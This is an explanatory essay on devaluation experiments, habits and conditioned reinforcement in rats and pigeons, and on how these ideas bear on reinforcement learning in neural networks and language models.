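Suppose a rat learns to press a lever for sucrose pellets and later becomes ill after eating them in its home cage. If the lever delivers nothing during the test, then to press less because of the illness, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. If the lever still delivered pellets, the rat could soon stop pressing because it disliked their taste, without ever having known what the lever produced.

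Withholding the pellets also begins to extinguish the pressing, so the experimenter needs to compare it with pressing for a food the animal still wants. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes a test that includes this comparison. Rats that worked on two levers for two kinds of pellet ate their fill of one kind. They then had five minutes with both levers and no pellets, followed by 15 minutes in which the levers delivered pellets again.

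Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe the first demonstration that devaluing an outcome can reduce the action that earned it, by Adams and Dickinson (1981). Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Some then repeatedly became ill after eating pellets, while others ate pellets and became ill at separate times. In a test without pellets, the first group pressed less than the second. Their pressing evidently depended on how much they now valued the pellets, and psychologists call such an action goal-directed.

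### Training and habit

In 1982 Adams found that rats pressed less for a devalued food after moderate training, but that extensive training made their pressing insensitive to devaluation. Psychologists call a learned action a habit if it does not decline when its outcome is devalued.

A cached value, which the animal uses without recalling the outcome, would explain how a habit survives devaluation. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates Adams's experiment with an artificial agent that gets a reward of 1 for pressing a lever and then entering the food tray. Poisoning the food changes the reward to −1. An agent that looks ahead to the food will stop pressing, but an agent that relies on a cached value still values pressing at 1, because the poisoning happened away from the lever.

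We can use the learning rule from the first section to predict what happens next. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat pressing as one step that leads directly to the food, and we set α to 0.2.

| Presses during the test | Cached value if no food comes | Cached value if the disliked food comes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.41 | −0.18 |

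The middle column is the same whether or not the experimenter has devalued the food. Such a habit therefore survives devaluation but extinguishes normally, and it declines even faster if pressing delivers the disliked food.

The rule does not explain why rats with less training are sensitive to devaluation. To explain that, we have to assume that animals can also plan, and that they shift from planning to using cached values with practice. One possible reason is that planning is more accurate but slower, so it is less useful once the cached values have become reliable.

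Later results only partly fit this account. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained separate groups of 10 or 11 rats to press a lever for 2, 8 or 16 days, and later gave the 16-day group another 15 days. Pressing was sensitive to devaluation in the middle of training but not at the beginning or the end. The late insensitivity agrees with Adams, but the early insensitivity can't come from long practice. Early in training, the rats may not yet have learned what the lever produced.

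Researchers have struggled to produce habits in people just by training them for longer. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments that failed to do so. But in work on behavior chains by Thrailkill, Elste and colleagues, extended practice did make people's first response less dependent on the second when they had learned only one chain.

The schedule of reward also affects how sensitive people are to devaluation. Reed, in *Reinforcer devaluation affects within-bout responses to a greater degree than bout-initiation responses*, had students press a space bar to invest in two fictitious countries, each with its own currency. One currency then fell from one pound per unit to a thousandth of a pound, and the students kept playing without seeing any returns. When each press had a fixed chance of a return, they pressed less for the devalued currency. When returns depended mainly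 on the passage of time, the effect was limited and appeared mostly when returns were frequent.

On the first of these schedules, devaluation reduced the presses within a rapid burst but not the presses that started a burst after a pause. Reed interprets the starting presses as habits and the rest as goal-directed. If this is right, a single response rate combines the two, and it may be too simple to ask whether pressing as a whole has become a habit.

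Stress, like long practice, can make choices less sensitive to devaluation. *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* reported this effect in a study of 58 people. When no outcome was devalued, the stressed participants learned as well as the others, and average accuracy reached 99%.

The devaluation may also be incomplete. In *Extinction of outcome-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer (PIT)*, another 58 people made an average of 354 responses for an outcome that was still attractive and 261 for a devalued one, 26% fewer. Their ratings of the devalued outcome's pleasantness had fallen only from 3.5 to 2.1, so some of the remaining responses could have been goal-directed, made for something they still mildly liked.

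An animal that ignores devaluation in one test may respond to it in another. In *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats*, rats pressed two levers for different foods and then ate their fill of one. They pressed less for that food in the box where they had trained, and also in a box where they had eaten ordinary chow. In a box where they had eaten junk food, they pressed both levers equally. Their behavior in the other two boxes shows that they had not forgotten what each lever produced. Neuroscientists have also restored goal-directed responding in overtrained rats by inactivating a small region of the prefrontal cortex. Apparent habits can therefore coexist with the knowledge needed for goal-directed action.

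### Two actions for one drink

The effect of devaluation on an action also depends on the action's place in a sequence. In experiments from the early 1990s, Balleine and Dickinson gave rats sucrose for pressing a lever, then made them ill once. In a later test without sucrose, the rats pressed at the usual rate unless they had tasted sucrose again since the illness. But they pushed the flap over the drinking tray less often even if they had not tasted it again. Robert Rescorla, in contrast, found that a single illness was enough to reduce lever pressing.

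Rescorla's boxes had no flap, so pressing was the last action before the reward. This suggested that devaluation affects the last action at once, but affects an earlier one only after the animal tastes the reward again. In 1995 Balleine and three colleagues tested this with hungry rats that had to make two responses in sequence to earn food pellets. When the rats were full from eating their ordinary diet, they made fewer of the second response but not of the first. If they had also eaten pellets while full before the test, they made fewer of the first response as well.

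Balleine and colleagues repeated this test with illness in 2005. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to press a lever and then pull a hanging chain, or the reverse, for water. No signal marked the change from one action to the other. After 15 sessions and half an hour without water, the rats had one 30-minute session in which the sequence earned a 20% sucrose solution.

The rats had learned the order of the two actions. They were most likely to make the second action within two seconds of the first, but making the second did not affect how soon they made the first again. In the sucrose session, they made the first action about 5.5 to 6 times a minute and the second about 6.5 to 7 times.

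Eight rats received lithium chloride immediately after the sucrose, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late for them to connect the illness with the sucrose. The next day, all the rats had 30 minutes with the lever and the hanging chain but nothing to drink. The rats that had become ill immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the two groups did not differ in the first action.

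A second experiment, with 16 new rats, shows that the first action had not become a habit. All the rats received lithium chloride directly after the sucrose session. The next day, with the lever and the hanging chain removed, half received 30 small deliveries of sucrose and half received water. In the test that followed, the sucrose group made fewer first actions than the water group, and both groups made equally few second actions.

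A habit should not have changed, because the rats performed neither action during the extra taste. They seem to have been performing the first action for sucrose, but with an outdated idea of how good it was. Balleine and Dickinson call the correction of this idea incentive learning. The animal has to experience the reward in its new condition before some of its actions change. The rats in Adams and Dickinson's original experiment had this opportunity because they ate the pellets several times.

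An action can also survive a loss of hunger. Rigoli describes a 1992 experiment in which Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then fed some of them. In a test without food, the full rats pressed as much as the hungry ones. Once pressing delivered food again, the full rats stopped after a few trials.

In both of the 2005 experiments, the sequence earned sucrose again in a later session. In the first experiment, the two groups started at similar rates, but the rats that had immediately become ill soon performed both actions far less than the others. In the second experiment, all the rats quickly cut back on both actions. The first action had persisted only while it did not deliver the disliked sucrose.

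It is less clear why the second action decreased without the rats tasting the sucrose again. Balleine and colleagues suggest that seeing the lever or hanging chain used just before the sucrose excites the rat through Pavlovian conditioning, and that illness removes this excitement directly. In 2003 Corbit and Balleine found that a cue paired separately with reward increased the second action of such a sequence but not the first, which supports this explanation. Alternatively, the second action could be tied to the sucrose's most noticeable features, which illness affects most, and the first action to vaguer ones.

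Each group had only eight rats, and the rats had far more practice with water than with sucrose. Some of the persistence in the first action could therefore have come from water, which had not been devalued. But water cannot be the whole reason, because tasting sucrose reduced the first action.

This result also differs from extinction in Thrailkill and Bouton's two-response chains, where withholding the reward for the second response eventually weakened the first. Devaluation can reduce the last step while temporarily leaving the step before it intact. But Balleine's experiments do not show whether a conditioned reinforcer keeps its strength, because no signal connected the actions.

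### Working for a cue whose food has gone bad

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, tested a conditioned reinforcer directly. According to Rigoli, their rats first saw a cue that came before a sugar solution. The experimenters then paired the sugar with illness, and afterward introduced a lever that produced the cue. The rats still learned to press the lever. They had never pressed it for sugar, so an old habit can't explain this, and apparently the hope of getting sugar can't either.

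Two years later, Burke, Franz and colleagues, in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, obtained the same result with 11 rats and flavored sucrose pellets. A 30-second cue came with three pellets. The experimenters then made some of the rats ill after they ate these pellets in their home cages, and repeated this until the rats refused the pellets. The other rats ate the pellets and became ill on different days.

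In the test, the experimenters removed the food cup and gave the rats two new responses. One produced the food cue for one second, on average once every two responses, and the other produced a control cue. Over three half-hour sessions, the rats responded more for the food cue, and devaluation made no detectable difference. With only 11 rats, a moderate difference could have gone undetected, and the preference for the food cue was only just statistically significant. The same pattern appeared in 12 rats in a second experiment, where damage to the amygdala, a brain region involved in learning about rewards, eliminated the preference.

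Burke and colleagues also wanted to know whether a cue can reinforce a response only because it brings a particular food to mind. To create such a cue, they used blocking, in which an animal learns little about a new cue if an old one already predicts the reward. They trained five rats in two stages, which look like this with banana and grape as the two flavors:

| Stage | Cues | Pellets | What the new cue adds |
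|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Banana | |
| 1 | B | Grape | |
| 2 | A with new cue X | Banana | Nothing, because A already predicts banana |
| 2 | B with new cue Y | Banana | The flavor, because B predicts equally good pellets of another flavor |

The rats liked both flavors equally, so they could learn from Y which flavor was coming but nothing new about how good the food would be. They worked more for Y than for X, and about as much for Y as for A. In a related experiment by Burke and colleagues (2008), devaluing the food abolished responding for a cue like Y. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, another region involved in predicting rewards, also stopped rats from working for this kind of cue, though they still worked for an ordinary one.

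A cue seems able to reinforce a new response in two ways. It can bring a particular food to mind, in which case it loses its power when the animal no longer wants that food. It can also carry a more general value that does not depend on wanting the food. An ordinary cue probably does both, and the general value is enough to keep the rat working after devaluation. The guidance reading describes Y well but does not easily account for the ordinary cue.

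The loss of responding for cues like Y suggests that a rat's aversion to pellets, learned at home, carries over to this kind of test. This weakens one possible defense of the guidance reading, that the rat does not expect the pellets to be bad in the test box. Rats do sometimes ignore devaluation in a particular setting, however, as the junk-food experiment showed. A better defense is that the cue makes the rat expect something good but no particular outcome, though this is hardly different from saying that the cue has value.

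Cues may acquire more of this general value in some rats than in others. In *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, sign-trackers did not reduce their approach to a reward cue after devaluation, even with extended training beforehand, while the other rats did. But the experiment measured only approach, and Rigoli points out that nobody has tested whether longer training makes a conditioned reinforcer more resistant to devaluation.

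### New ends or cached values

Rigoli argues that the rats in Parkinson's study had come to treat the cue as an end in itself. If a rat still presses for the cue when it no longer wants the sugar, the cue must have acquired a positive score of its own. On this account, pairing the cue with sugar first gives it a cached value, which the rat then uses as the cue's score when planning.

Rigoli also suggests why evolution might have produced such ends. Planning every action through to its final result is too much work, just as a chess player can't consider every possible sequence of moves. Money is useful in most situations, so a person who simply seeks money doesn't have to work out each time what it will buy.

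Devaluation experiments support the first part of this argument better than the second. A cached value can reinforce pressing without being part of a plan. Suppose the cue's value is 1 and the value of pressing starts at 0. If the cue follows a press, the learning rule with α at 0.2 raises the value of pressing to 0.2, just as food would. The rat presses more without having to think of the cue as something it wants. This explains the results of Parkinson and Burke equally well, without assuming that the rat has acquired a new goal.

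An experimenter could separate the two accounts by treating the cue as the outcome and devaluing it. The rat would first learn to press a lever for the cue. The experimenter would then make the cue unpleasant, away from the lever, and test pressing when it no longer produces the cue. If the rat presses to get the cue, it should press less. If only the cached value of pressing matters, it should keep pressing until the response extinguishes.

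Stahlman, Elliott and Leising tried devaluing a conditioned reinforcer in 2021. In *Reexposure to a Conditioned Reinforcer Following Outcome Elevation and Devaluation*, Nerz, Bond and colleagues report that pairing the cue with a mild shock once did not reduce rats' pressing for it, compared with presenting the cue and shock at separate times. Pressing fell only if the rats had been exposed to the cue again, either in a second pairing with shock or in a separate session.

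This resembles what Balleine and colleagues found with sucrose, and it gives Rigoli's account some support. If the cue had a single cached value, the shock should have lowered it without the rats needing to meet the cue again without shock. The rats may have had to learn from experience that they now disliked the cue, as they do with food. But the extra session could also have extinguished the cue slightly, since no food followed it. The second pairing with shock is even less informative, because two shocks should make a cue more unpleasant than one.

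The persistence of second-order cues after devaluation does not settle the matter either, since a cached value can explain it too.

### Extinction after devaluation

Neither account implies that a cue will keep its power indefinitely. If a cue has a cached value, making its food unattractive somewhere else does not change that value. But the value falls whenever a press produces the cue without food, and it should fall at the same rate whether or not the rat still wants the food. So the fact that a cue survives devaluation is no reason to expect it to extinguish more slowly.

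In an experiment by Nerz and colleagues, 24 rats learned to press a lever for a cue that had been paired with sucrose or chocolate-flavored pellets, and they preferred that lever to one that did nothing. As predicted, they pressed less in their second session than in their first, and less again in a later test. Some of this decline may have come from waning interest in the levers generally, because the drop from the first session to the second was not clearly limited to the lever that produced the cue.

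By contrast, the 12 undamaged rats in Burke and colleagues' second experiment showed a growing preference for the food cue over the control cue across three days. The food cue was not necessarily getting stronger, because the preference measure (the difference between the two responses divided by their total) can rise while both responses fall. If a rat goes from 60 responses for the food cue and 40 for the control cue to 30 and 10, the measure rises from 0.2 to 0.5, although responding for the food cue has halved. Three sessions are also too few to compare how long cues last with and without devaluation.

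Extinction makes it hard to call the cue an end in the same sense as food. A hungry rat stays interested in food even when nothing else follows it, but it loses interest in a cue that no longer comes with food. Rigoli accepts that conditioned reinforcers extinguish but suggests that their value may persist and return later or in another setting, as extinguished responses to cues often do. If so, the cue would be a more lasting end than its loss of value in a single box suggests, but no one has yet tested this with an animal working for the cue.

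## Whether different measures of strength agree

The experiments so far have measured a cue's strength in several ways, and the measures often disagree. If a cue had a single amount of value, they should rise and fall together. Timothy Shahan, a psychologist at Utah State University, has used one of the disagreements to argue that conditioned reinforcers may not strengthen behavior at all.

| Measure | What it detects | What else can change it |
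|---|---|---|
| Response rate | How fast the animal responds for the cue | Excitement, or a schedule that favors slow or fast responding |
| Choice | Which of two cues or situations the animal prefers | What a cue indicates about where food will come next |
| Learning of a new response | Whether the cue can establish an action | Anything that helps the animal remember what it did |
| Effort | How many responses the animal will make for one presentation | Hunger and fatigue |
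| Resistance to change | How much of the usual responding survives a disruption | How much food the animal gets in that situation |

### How the measures come apart

Response rate and choice can give different estimates of the same cue's strength. Thrailkill (2013), in *Token reinforcement and resistance to change*, describes a 1969 experiment by Schuster in which pigeons chose between two terminal links. In both links, a blue light and a buzzer accompanied food, but in one, every 11th peck also produced the light and buzzer without food. The pigeons preferred the link without these extra presentations. The review of concurrent-chains experiments discussed earlier found that extra cues of this kind raise responding inside a link without making animals prefer it.

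A pigeon may respond at the same rate for two cues even if it would work harder for one of them. If one peck produces either cue, the pigeon may peck at full speed for both, and only raising the number of pecks required will show which it values more. Tan and Hackenberg (2015), in *Pigeons' demand and preference for specific and generalized conditioned reinforcers*, raised the number of pecks required for tokens that pigeons could exchange for food or water, both from session to session and within a session. They measured choice between the tokens separately.

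A cue may help a rat find the correct lever quickly, but once the rat chooses correctly every time, a stronger cue cannot improve its score.

Even measures from a single test can differ. In *Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits* (King, Tripi and colleagues, 2021), 1,528 rats could poke their noses into a hole to earn three-second presentations of a lever that had previously signaled food. The researchers measured how many pokes the rats made, how many presentations they earned, and how often they pressed the lever each time it appeared. Sign-trackers scored highest on all three. But the tendency to approach the lever during training explained 38% of the variation in pressing among males and 48% among females, and much less of the variation in the other two measures. The closer relationship with pressing is unsurprising, since pressing is itself a form of approach. The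 weaker relationships mean that a rat's interest in a cue is only a rough guide to how hard it will work for it.

### Resistance to change

To measure resistance to change, an experimenter lets responding settle in two alternating situations, each with its own signal. The experimenter then disrupts both in the same way, for instance by feeding the animal before the session, and compares each response rate with its rate before the disruption. Suppose a pigeon pecks 60 times a minute at a red key and 20 times at a green one, and after a meal it pecks 30 and 16 times. Pecking at red is still faster, but it has fallen to 50% of its usual rate, while pecking at green has fallen only to 80%. Pecking at green is therefore more resistant to change.

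Behavioral momentum theory compares response rate to the velocity of a moving body and resistance to change to its mass. In its simplest form,

log(B₂ / B₁) = −f / m.

B₁ and B₂ are the response rates before and during the disruption, f is the size of the disruption, and m is the behavioral "mass". The base-10 logarithms of 0.5 and 0.8 are about −0.30 and −0.10, so pecking at green has about three times the mass of pecking at red.

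In 1990 Nevin and colleagues showed that response rate and resistance to disruption can move in opposite directions. According to Thrailkill, pigeons earned food on a variable-interval two-minute schedule in two situations, about 30 deliveries an hour in each. In one situation, they also received an average of 80 free deliveries an hour. The free food made them peck more slowly, but their pecking was more resistant to disruption. *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change* (2025) also cites a pigeon experiment in which short and long access to food produced similar response rates but different resistance, although the effects of reward size vary from study to study.

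Momentum theorists explain these results by proposing that the relation between a response and food sets the response rate, while the relation between the situation and food sets resistance to change. Podlesnik and Shahan (2008), in *Response-Reinforcer Relations and Resistance to Change*, weakened the first relation by delaying some food deliveries or giving them regardless of responding. Resistance stayed the same or fell slightly, a small effect compared with that of the relation between the situation and food.

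Nevin and Grace (2000) propose in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect* that resistance to change and preference measure the same quantity, which builds up through the animal's history of reward in a situation. On this view, response rate is a poor measure of strength, and a cue that strengthens behavior should make that behavior harder to disrupt.

### More signals without more persistence

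Shahan and his colleague Christopher Podlesnik tested this with observing responses in a 2005 experiment, which Thrailkill describes. In each of two situations, pecks at one key brought food during some periods and nothing during others, and the key looked the same throughout. The food periods used a random-interval 120-second schedule, which is like a variable-interval schedule except that food is equally likely to become available at any moment. Pecks at an observing key showed which kind of period was in effect.

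Observing produced the signals on a random-interval 15-second schedule in one situation and a random-interval 60-second schedule in the other. The pigeons observed faster where signals were more frequent. But when Shahan and Podlesnik fed the birds before sessions or stopped the food, observing fell by the same proportion in both situations.

Once food stopped, more frequent signals also meant more signals without food. As in the new-response test, a stronger reinforcer could therefore have lost its power faster, hiding a real difference in strength. This cannot explain the result found while food was still given, because the signals were still paired with it.

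Three experiments published in 2008 varied the value of the food signal instead of how often it appeared:

| What differed between situations | Food | Observing before disruption | Resistance to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005: frequent or infrequent signals | Same | Faster with frequent signals | Same |
| 2008, first: free food in one, which made the signal less informative | More with free food | Slower with free food | Greater with free food |
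| 2008, second: food periods less likely in one | Less where food periods were rarer | Faster where food periods were rarer | Lower where food periods were rarer |
| 2008, third: signals of different value | Similar | Usually faster for the more valuable signal | Same |

A signal for a food period is more valuable when food periods are rarer, because it shortens the average wait for food by more. Suppose food comes every 120 seconds on average during food periods. If these periods take up half the time, the signal cuts the average wait from 240 seconds to 120. If they take up a quarter, it cuts the wait from 480 seconds to 120, a reduction three times as large, but the animal gets only half as much food. In this kind of comparison, the pigeons responded faster when the signal was more valuable, but their responding was more resistant to change when they got more food.

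Shahan and Podlesnik recognized that their resistance measure might miss the strengthening effect of signals. If resistance depends on how well a situation predicts a reinforcer, a signal's strengthening effect requires second-order conditioning, in which the situation is linked to the signal and the signal to food. That conditioning may be weak. The situation was also directly associated with food, which may have hidden any contribution from the signals.

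Thrailkill tried to remove this problem by giving food only in a separate exchange period. Nine pigeons pecked keys of two colors, on variable-interval schedules of 5 and 20 seconds, to earn tokens on a touchscreen. They later pecked the tokens to get food. After a large meal, pecking for the more frequent tokens was more resistant in eight of the nine birds. After a smaller meal, this was true of six, and the difference was not significant. Session-by-session comparisons found no significant difference after either meal.

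Thrailkill calls this weak support for strengthening. The birds spent much of their time pecking at tokens they could not yet exchange, so they earned only about 3.8 and 1.9 tokens a minute instead of the planned 12 and 3. Each token could also be exchanged for food, so more tokens meant more food. The same problem affects the 1981 chain experiment by Nevin, Mandell and Yarensky, which also found that the initial link was harder to disrupt when the terminal link ended in a longer meal.

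*Signals, resistance to change, and conditioned reinforcement in a multiple schedule* (2008) tested signals that filled the delay between a peck and food by moving them during disruption. Removing the signal from one situation made little difference to resistance to disruption. Adding it to a situation with an unsignaled delay raised response rates, and the study concludes that the signal was a conditioned reinforcer. This too suggests that a cue can make an animal respond more without doing much to make the responding last.

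In *Matching and Conditioned Reinforcement Rate*, Shahan, Podlesnik and Jimenez-Gomez (2006) gave pigeons two observing keys and found that the birds' choices followed the relative rates at which the keys produced the food signal. Delay-reduction theory does not predict this, because it has no term for how often a signal appears when the rate of food stays the same. In Schuster's experiment, by contrast, extra cues did not attract birds to a terminal link.

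These findings need not conflict. Cues seem to affect which response an animal makes within a situation and how fast it responds. Food seems to determine how attractive the situation is and how well responding persists there. Choice would then include two different measures. Preference for a situation may agree with resistance to change, as Nevin and Grace propose, while choice between two keys in the same situation may agree with response rate.

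### Lights that predicted the next food

If cues mainly affect what an animal does next, they may do so by indicating where food will come. Michael Davison and William Baum tested this in *Do Conditional Reinforcers Count?* (2006). Their pigeons pecked at two keys, and the ratio of food between the keys changed several times a session without any signal. Right after getting food, pigeons in such experiments strongly prefer the key that produced it. Davison and Baum call this a preference pulse in *Local effects of delayed food* (2007) and report that it lasts for 20 to 25 seconds, or about 10 to 20 pecks.

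In the 2006 experiment, some pecks turned on the food hopper's light but produced no food. The light's effect depended on what it predicted about the next food rather than on its past pairing with food. When the light tended to come from the key that was giving more food, the birds pecked more at that key just after the light. When Davison and Baum arranged for the light to come more often from the key that was giving less food, the birds moved toward the other key. If the light were simply a reinforcer, the birds should have pecked more at the key that produced it in both cases. A light that had never accompanied food had similar effects when it predicted the same thing.

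This is strong evidence that a cue can guide choice without having been paired with food, but weaker evidence that paired cues have no value, because a preference pulse measures where a bird goes in the few seconds after the cue. A light could slightly strengthen the peck that produced it even if the bird then switches to the other key because of what the light signals.

Davison and Baum came to doubt that even food strengthens behavior. They cite Krägeloh, Davison and Elliffe (2005), who found that the effect of food on the next few pecks depended on whether more food was likely from the same key. In their own 2007 experiment with five pigeons, Davison and Baum varied the delay between a peck and food. A longer delay on one key increased the birds' preference for the other key after food. If each food delivery strengthens the peck before it according only to its own size and delay, a delay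 on the other key should not matter. However, preference is a comparison between keys, so a theory in which choice depends on relative strength could explain at least part of this result.

### Shahan's signpost account

Shahan (2010), in *Conditioned Reinforcement and Response Strength*, brings these findings together. The argument has four main premises:

1. Resistance to change is a better measure of response strength than response rate.
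2. When the amount of food stays the same, more frequent or more valuable cues do not increase resistance to change.
3. Cues can still raise response rates and alter choice.
4. At least some of these effects depend on what the cues predict about food.

Shahan concludes that a conditioned reinforcer may be a signpost or a means to an end. This is a version of the guidance reading, which he considers plausible but not proven. He also takes seriously the possibility that primary reinforcers do not strengthen behavior either.

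Much of the argument depends on the first premise. If resistance mostly reflects how much food comes in a situation, a cue could strengthen a response without affecting resistance. The second premise would then show a limit of resistance as a measure of strength. The fourth premise does not depend on resistance, so the signpost account could be right even if momentum theory is wrong about strength.

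### Cues that change learning

Ben Williams has defended conditioned reinforcement with a different measure, how quickly an animal learns which choice is correct. He first had to exclude two other ways in which a cue could help when food comes after a delay:

- In marking, a noticeable event just after a choice makes the choice easier to remember when food arrives.
- In bridging, an event that fills the delay helps the animal connect the choice with the food.

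Neither requires the cue to have value. Edgar's thesis on marking describes the original demonstration by Lieberman, McIntosh and Thomas in 1979. They picked up rats immediately after each choice in a T-shaped maze, correct or not, and rewarded correct choices more than a minute later. The rats still learned the correct side. Being picked up followed both choices, so it could not have reinforced one more than the other.

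Williams (1991), in *Marking and bridging versus conditioned reinforcement*, compared all three explanations in four rats. A light or a noise indicated which of two levers was correct, and food followed a correct press after 3, 6 or 12 seconds. Once a rat had made ten correct choices in a row, Williams reversed the rule and the rat had to learn again. The number of trials the rats needed, compared with having no tone during the delay, was:

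| Tone during the delay | Choices it followed | Trials needed (no tone = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Correct only | 0.31 |
| Brief, at the start | Correct only | 0.41 |
| Brief, at the start (marking) | Correct and incorrect | 0.98 |
| Throughout (bridging) | Correct and incorrect | 1.05 |

A tone that followed only correct choices reduced the number of trials by 60 to 70%, while the same tone after every choice did not help. One rat died before completing the 12-second conditions, but the other three showed the same pattern. Marking and bridging evidently can't explain the benefit here, although other experiments have shown that both effects exist.

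The signpost account could explain this, however. A tone that follows only correct choices reliably signals food, so a rat could use it to work out which lever leads to food. In the same year, Williams and Dunn had published a result that is harder for the signpost account to explain. *Serial discrimination reversal learning in pigeons as a function of signal properties* (Ploog and Williams, 2013) describes how rats received a tone and food after half of their correct choices. Adding the tone alone after the other half greatly reduced both the errors and the number of food deliveries the rats needed to learn. These rats needed fewer food deliveries than rats that received food after every correct choice. The tone had no consistent effect if it was never paired with food, and it substituted less well for food when only a third of the tones came with food.

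Ploog and Williams argue that a conditioned-value account fits these results and that a signpost account does not obviously fit them. But food followed half the correct choices and none of the incorrect ones, and only correct choices produced the tone, so even without food the tone showed that the rat had chosen the correct lever. The results rule out the idea that a cue can only direct the animal's next movement, but the animal may still use the cue to learn where food comes from.

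Ploog and Williams's own experiment is harder for a purely informational account to explain. Pigeons chose between red and green, with a six-second delay before food. They learned well when a light followed only correct choices, or when different lights followed correct and incorrect ones. They learned poorly when a light followed only incorrect choices, although its absence after a correct choice was just as informative in principle. One would expect this if the cue has to acquire value from food. A defender of guidance can reply that the absence of a light is hard to notice, especially since the keys were also dark between trials.

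Bell and Williams found that an informative middle signal raised responding in the initial link. This finding also leaves open whether the signal acted as a reinforcer or a signpost, because a signpost too becomes more useful when it is more informative.

### Is response strength a single quantity?

Some psychologists now question whether "response strength" explains anything. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* (2024) points out that researchers use the term in several ways. Skinner used it to mean only the probability of a response. Killeen and Hall (2001) treated strength as an unobserved quantity underlying several measures and used factor analysis to relate the measures to it. Palmer (2021) treats strength as a way to interpret complex situations in which nobody can measure the probability of a response.

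The 2024 paper argues that none of these uses supplies a mechanism. In Killeen and Hall's model, overall response rate matched the hidden quantity perfectly, so the hidden quantity added no information beyond the rate. If strength is only a summary of several measures, saying that a cue increased it does not explain why any of them changed. The paper concludes that more data alone cannot resolve the debate and proposes a mathematical model in which consequences select behavior somewhat as natural selection favors traits.

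*Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response-independent schedules* (2022) describes another alternative to strengthening, Baum's proposal that food induces activities related to getting and eating it, and that cues correlated with food come to induce them too. This easily explains provoked pecking, but it less easily explains why Bejarano and Hackenberg's birds learned to pause when pauses produced the next signal.

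The paper is right that using one word for several measures doesn't identify a mechanism, but data can still show whether one number is enough to describe a cue's effects. The evidence above suggests that it isn't, because a single strength would have to both increase to explain why observing was faster and stay constant to explain why resistance was equal. Two quantities would describe these results better than one: how much a response gains from its consequences, and how well the situation predicts food. A cue's ability to indicate where food will come might require a third.

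### What each account predicts when reward stops

Suppose two responses produce cues at different rates, both situations provide the same amount of food, and the food then stops.

If cues have cached value, both cues should keep reinforcing responses for a while, and the response with the stronger cue should last longer if both cues have appeared equally often without food. Under momentum theory, the two responses should keep similar proportions of their original rates, because food was equally frequent in both situations. Under the signpost account, a cue should lose its effect once the animal learns that the cue no longer leads to food, however often they appeared together before. Learning this could take a long time if the food was irregular, so slow extinction alone does not favor cached value.

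A better test would separate a cue's past pairing with food from what it currently predicts. Pigeons could first see flashes A and B with food equally often, and flash C never with food. For a short period, pecks at the left key would then produce each flash without food. A would signal that the next food was likely on the left, while B and C would signal that it was likely on the right. Finally, the experimenter would stop the food and let left pecks produce A for one group of birds, B for another and C for a third.

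If only past pairing matters, A and B should support equal pecking on the left and C should support less. If only prediction matters, A should support more than B, and B should support no more than C. If both matter, A should support the most and C the least. The difference between B and C would then measure the value B retains from past pairing, and counting presentations until that difference disappeared would show how long that value lasts without reward.

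## What carries over to the training of neural networks

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding what it does. The program, called an agent, observes a state, takes an action and reaches a new state. Sometimes it also receives a reward, which is a number. In modern systems the agent is usually a neural network, whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The agent's policy selects actions by giving each possible action a probability. Training changes the weights so that actions followed by more reward become more probable.

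For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The reward often comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that answers run from about 500 tokens for easy mathematics to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Models that use tools over many turns routinely produce 100,000 tokens or more before the reward. The early tokens, like the early links in the pigeon's chain, come long before any reward.

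Many methods also train a critic, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come from each state. This value estimate, V(s), changes in proportion to the error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where s and s′ are the states before and after the action, r is the reward for that step, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. This is the first section's learning rule in the version where each light takes on a fraction of the next light's value. It has some support in the brain as well. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes work by Schultz and colleagues in which the firing of dopamine neurons reflected the difference between expected and actual value.

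### Four meanings of a learned means

Suppose a model writes programs and gets a reward only if the finished program works. During training, it starts to test its programs before submitting them. Testing is a means to the reward, but "the model has learned to value testing" could mean four different things.

| What training produced | In the example | Nearest laboratory counterpart |
|---|---|---|
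| A high value estimate | The critic predicts more reward once the tests have run | The cached value of a cue |
| A disposition in the policy | The model usually runs tests at this point | A learned response, possibly a habit |
| A represented goal | The model finds another way to run the tests if the first way fails | A goal-directed action |
| A state that a reward model pays for | A second network gives points for running tests | Food |

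Unlike a rat's cached value, a critic's value estimate often plays no part in choosing actions. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training method, the critic only helps to score the policy's actions during training. Developers can delete the critic afterward without changing the model's output. A high value estimate therefore affects later behavior only if it has already changed the policy.

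A disposition in the policy is a much broader category than a habit, because it covers everything the policy does, including careful planning. Frequent testing alone does not show that the model would keep testing out of habit when testing was pointless. The policy's dispositions also share weights, so strengthening one in programming tasks may change what the model does in other tasks.

Abel and Ho (2026) describe two properties of represented goals in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, though they do not offer them as a strict definition. A goal directs behavior toward whatever would achieve it, and it combines with new knowledge. For example, a person who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start stretching. Abel and Ho treat devaluation as a test of the second property, but the test is hard to transfer to language models, which have no appetite and cannot be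 made full or ill as a rat can. Telling a model that a program's tests are broken changes what it knows about the means of getting a working program, but not how attractive a working program is. A user can also give a model a goal in one sentence, without any training.

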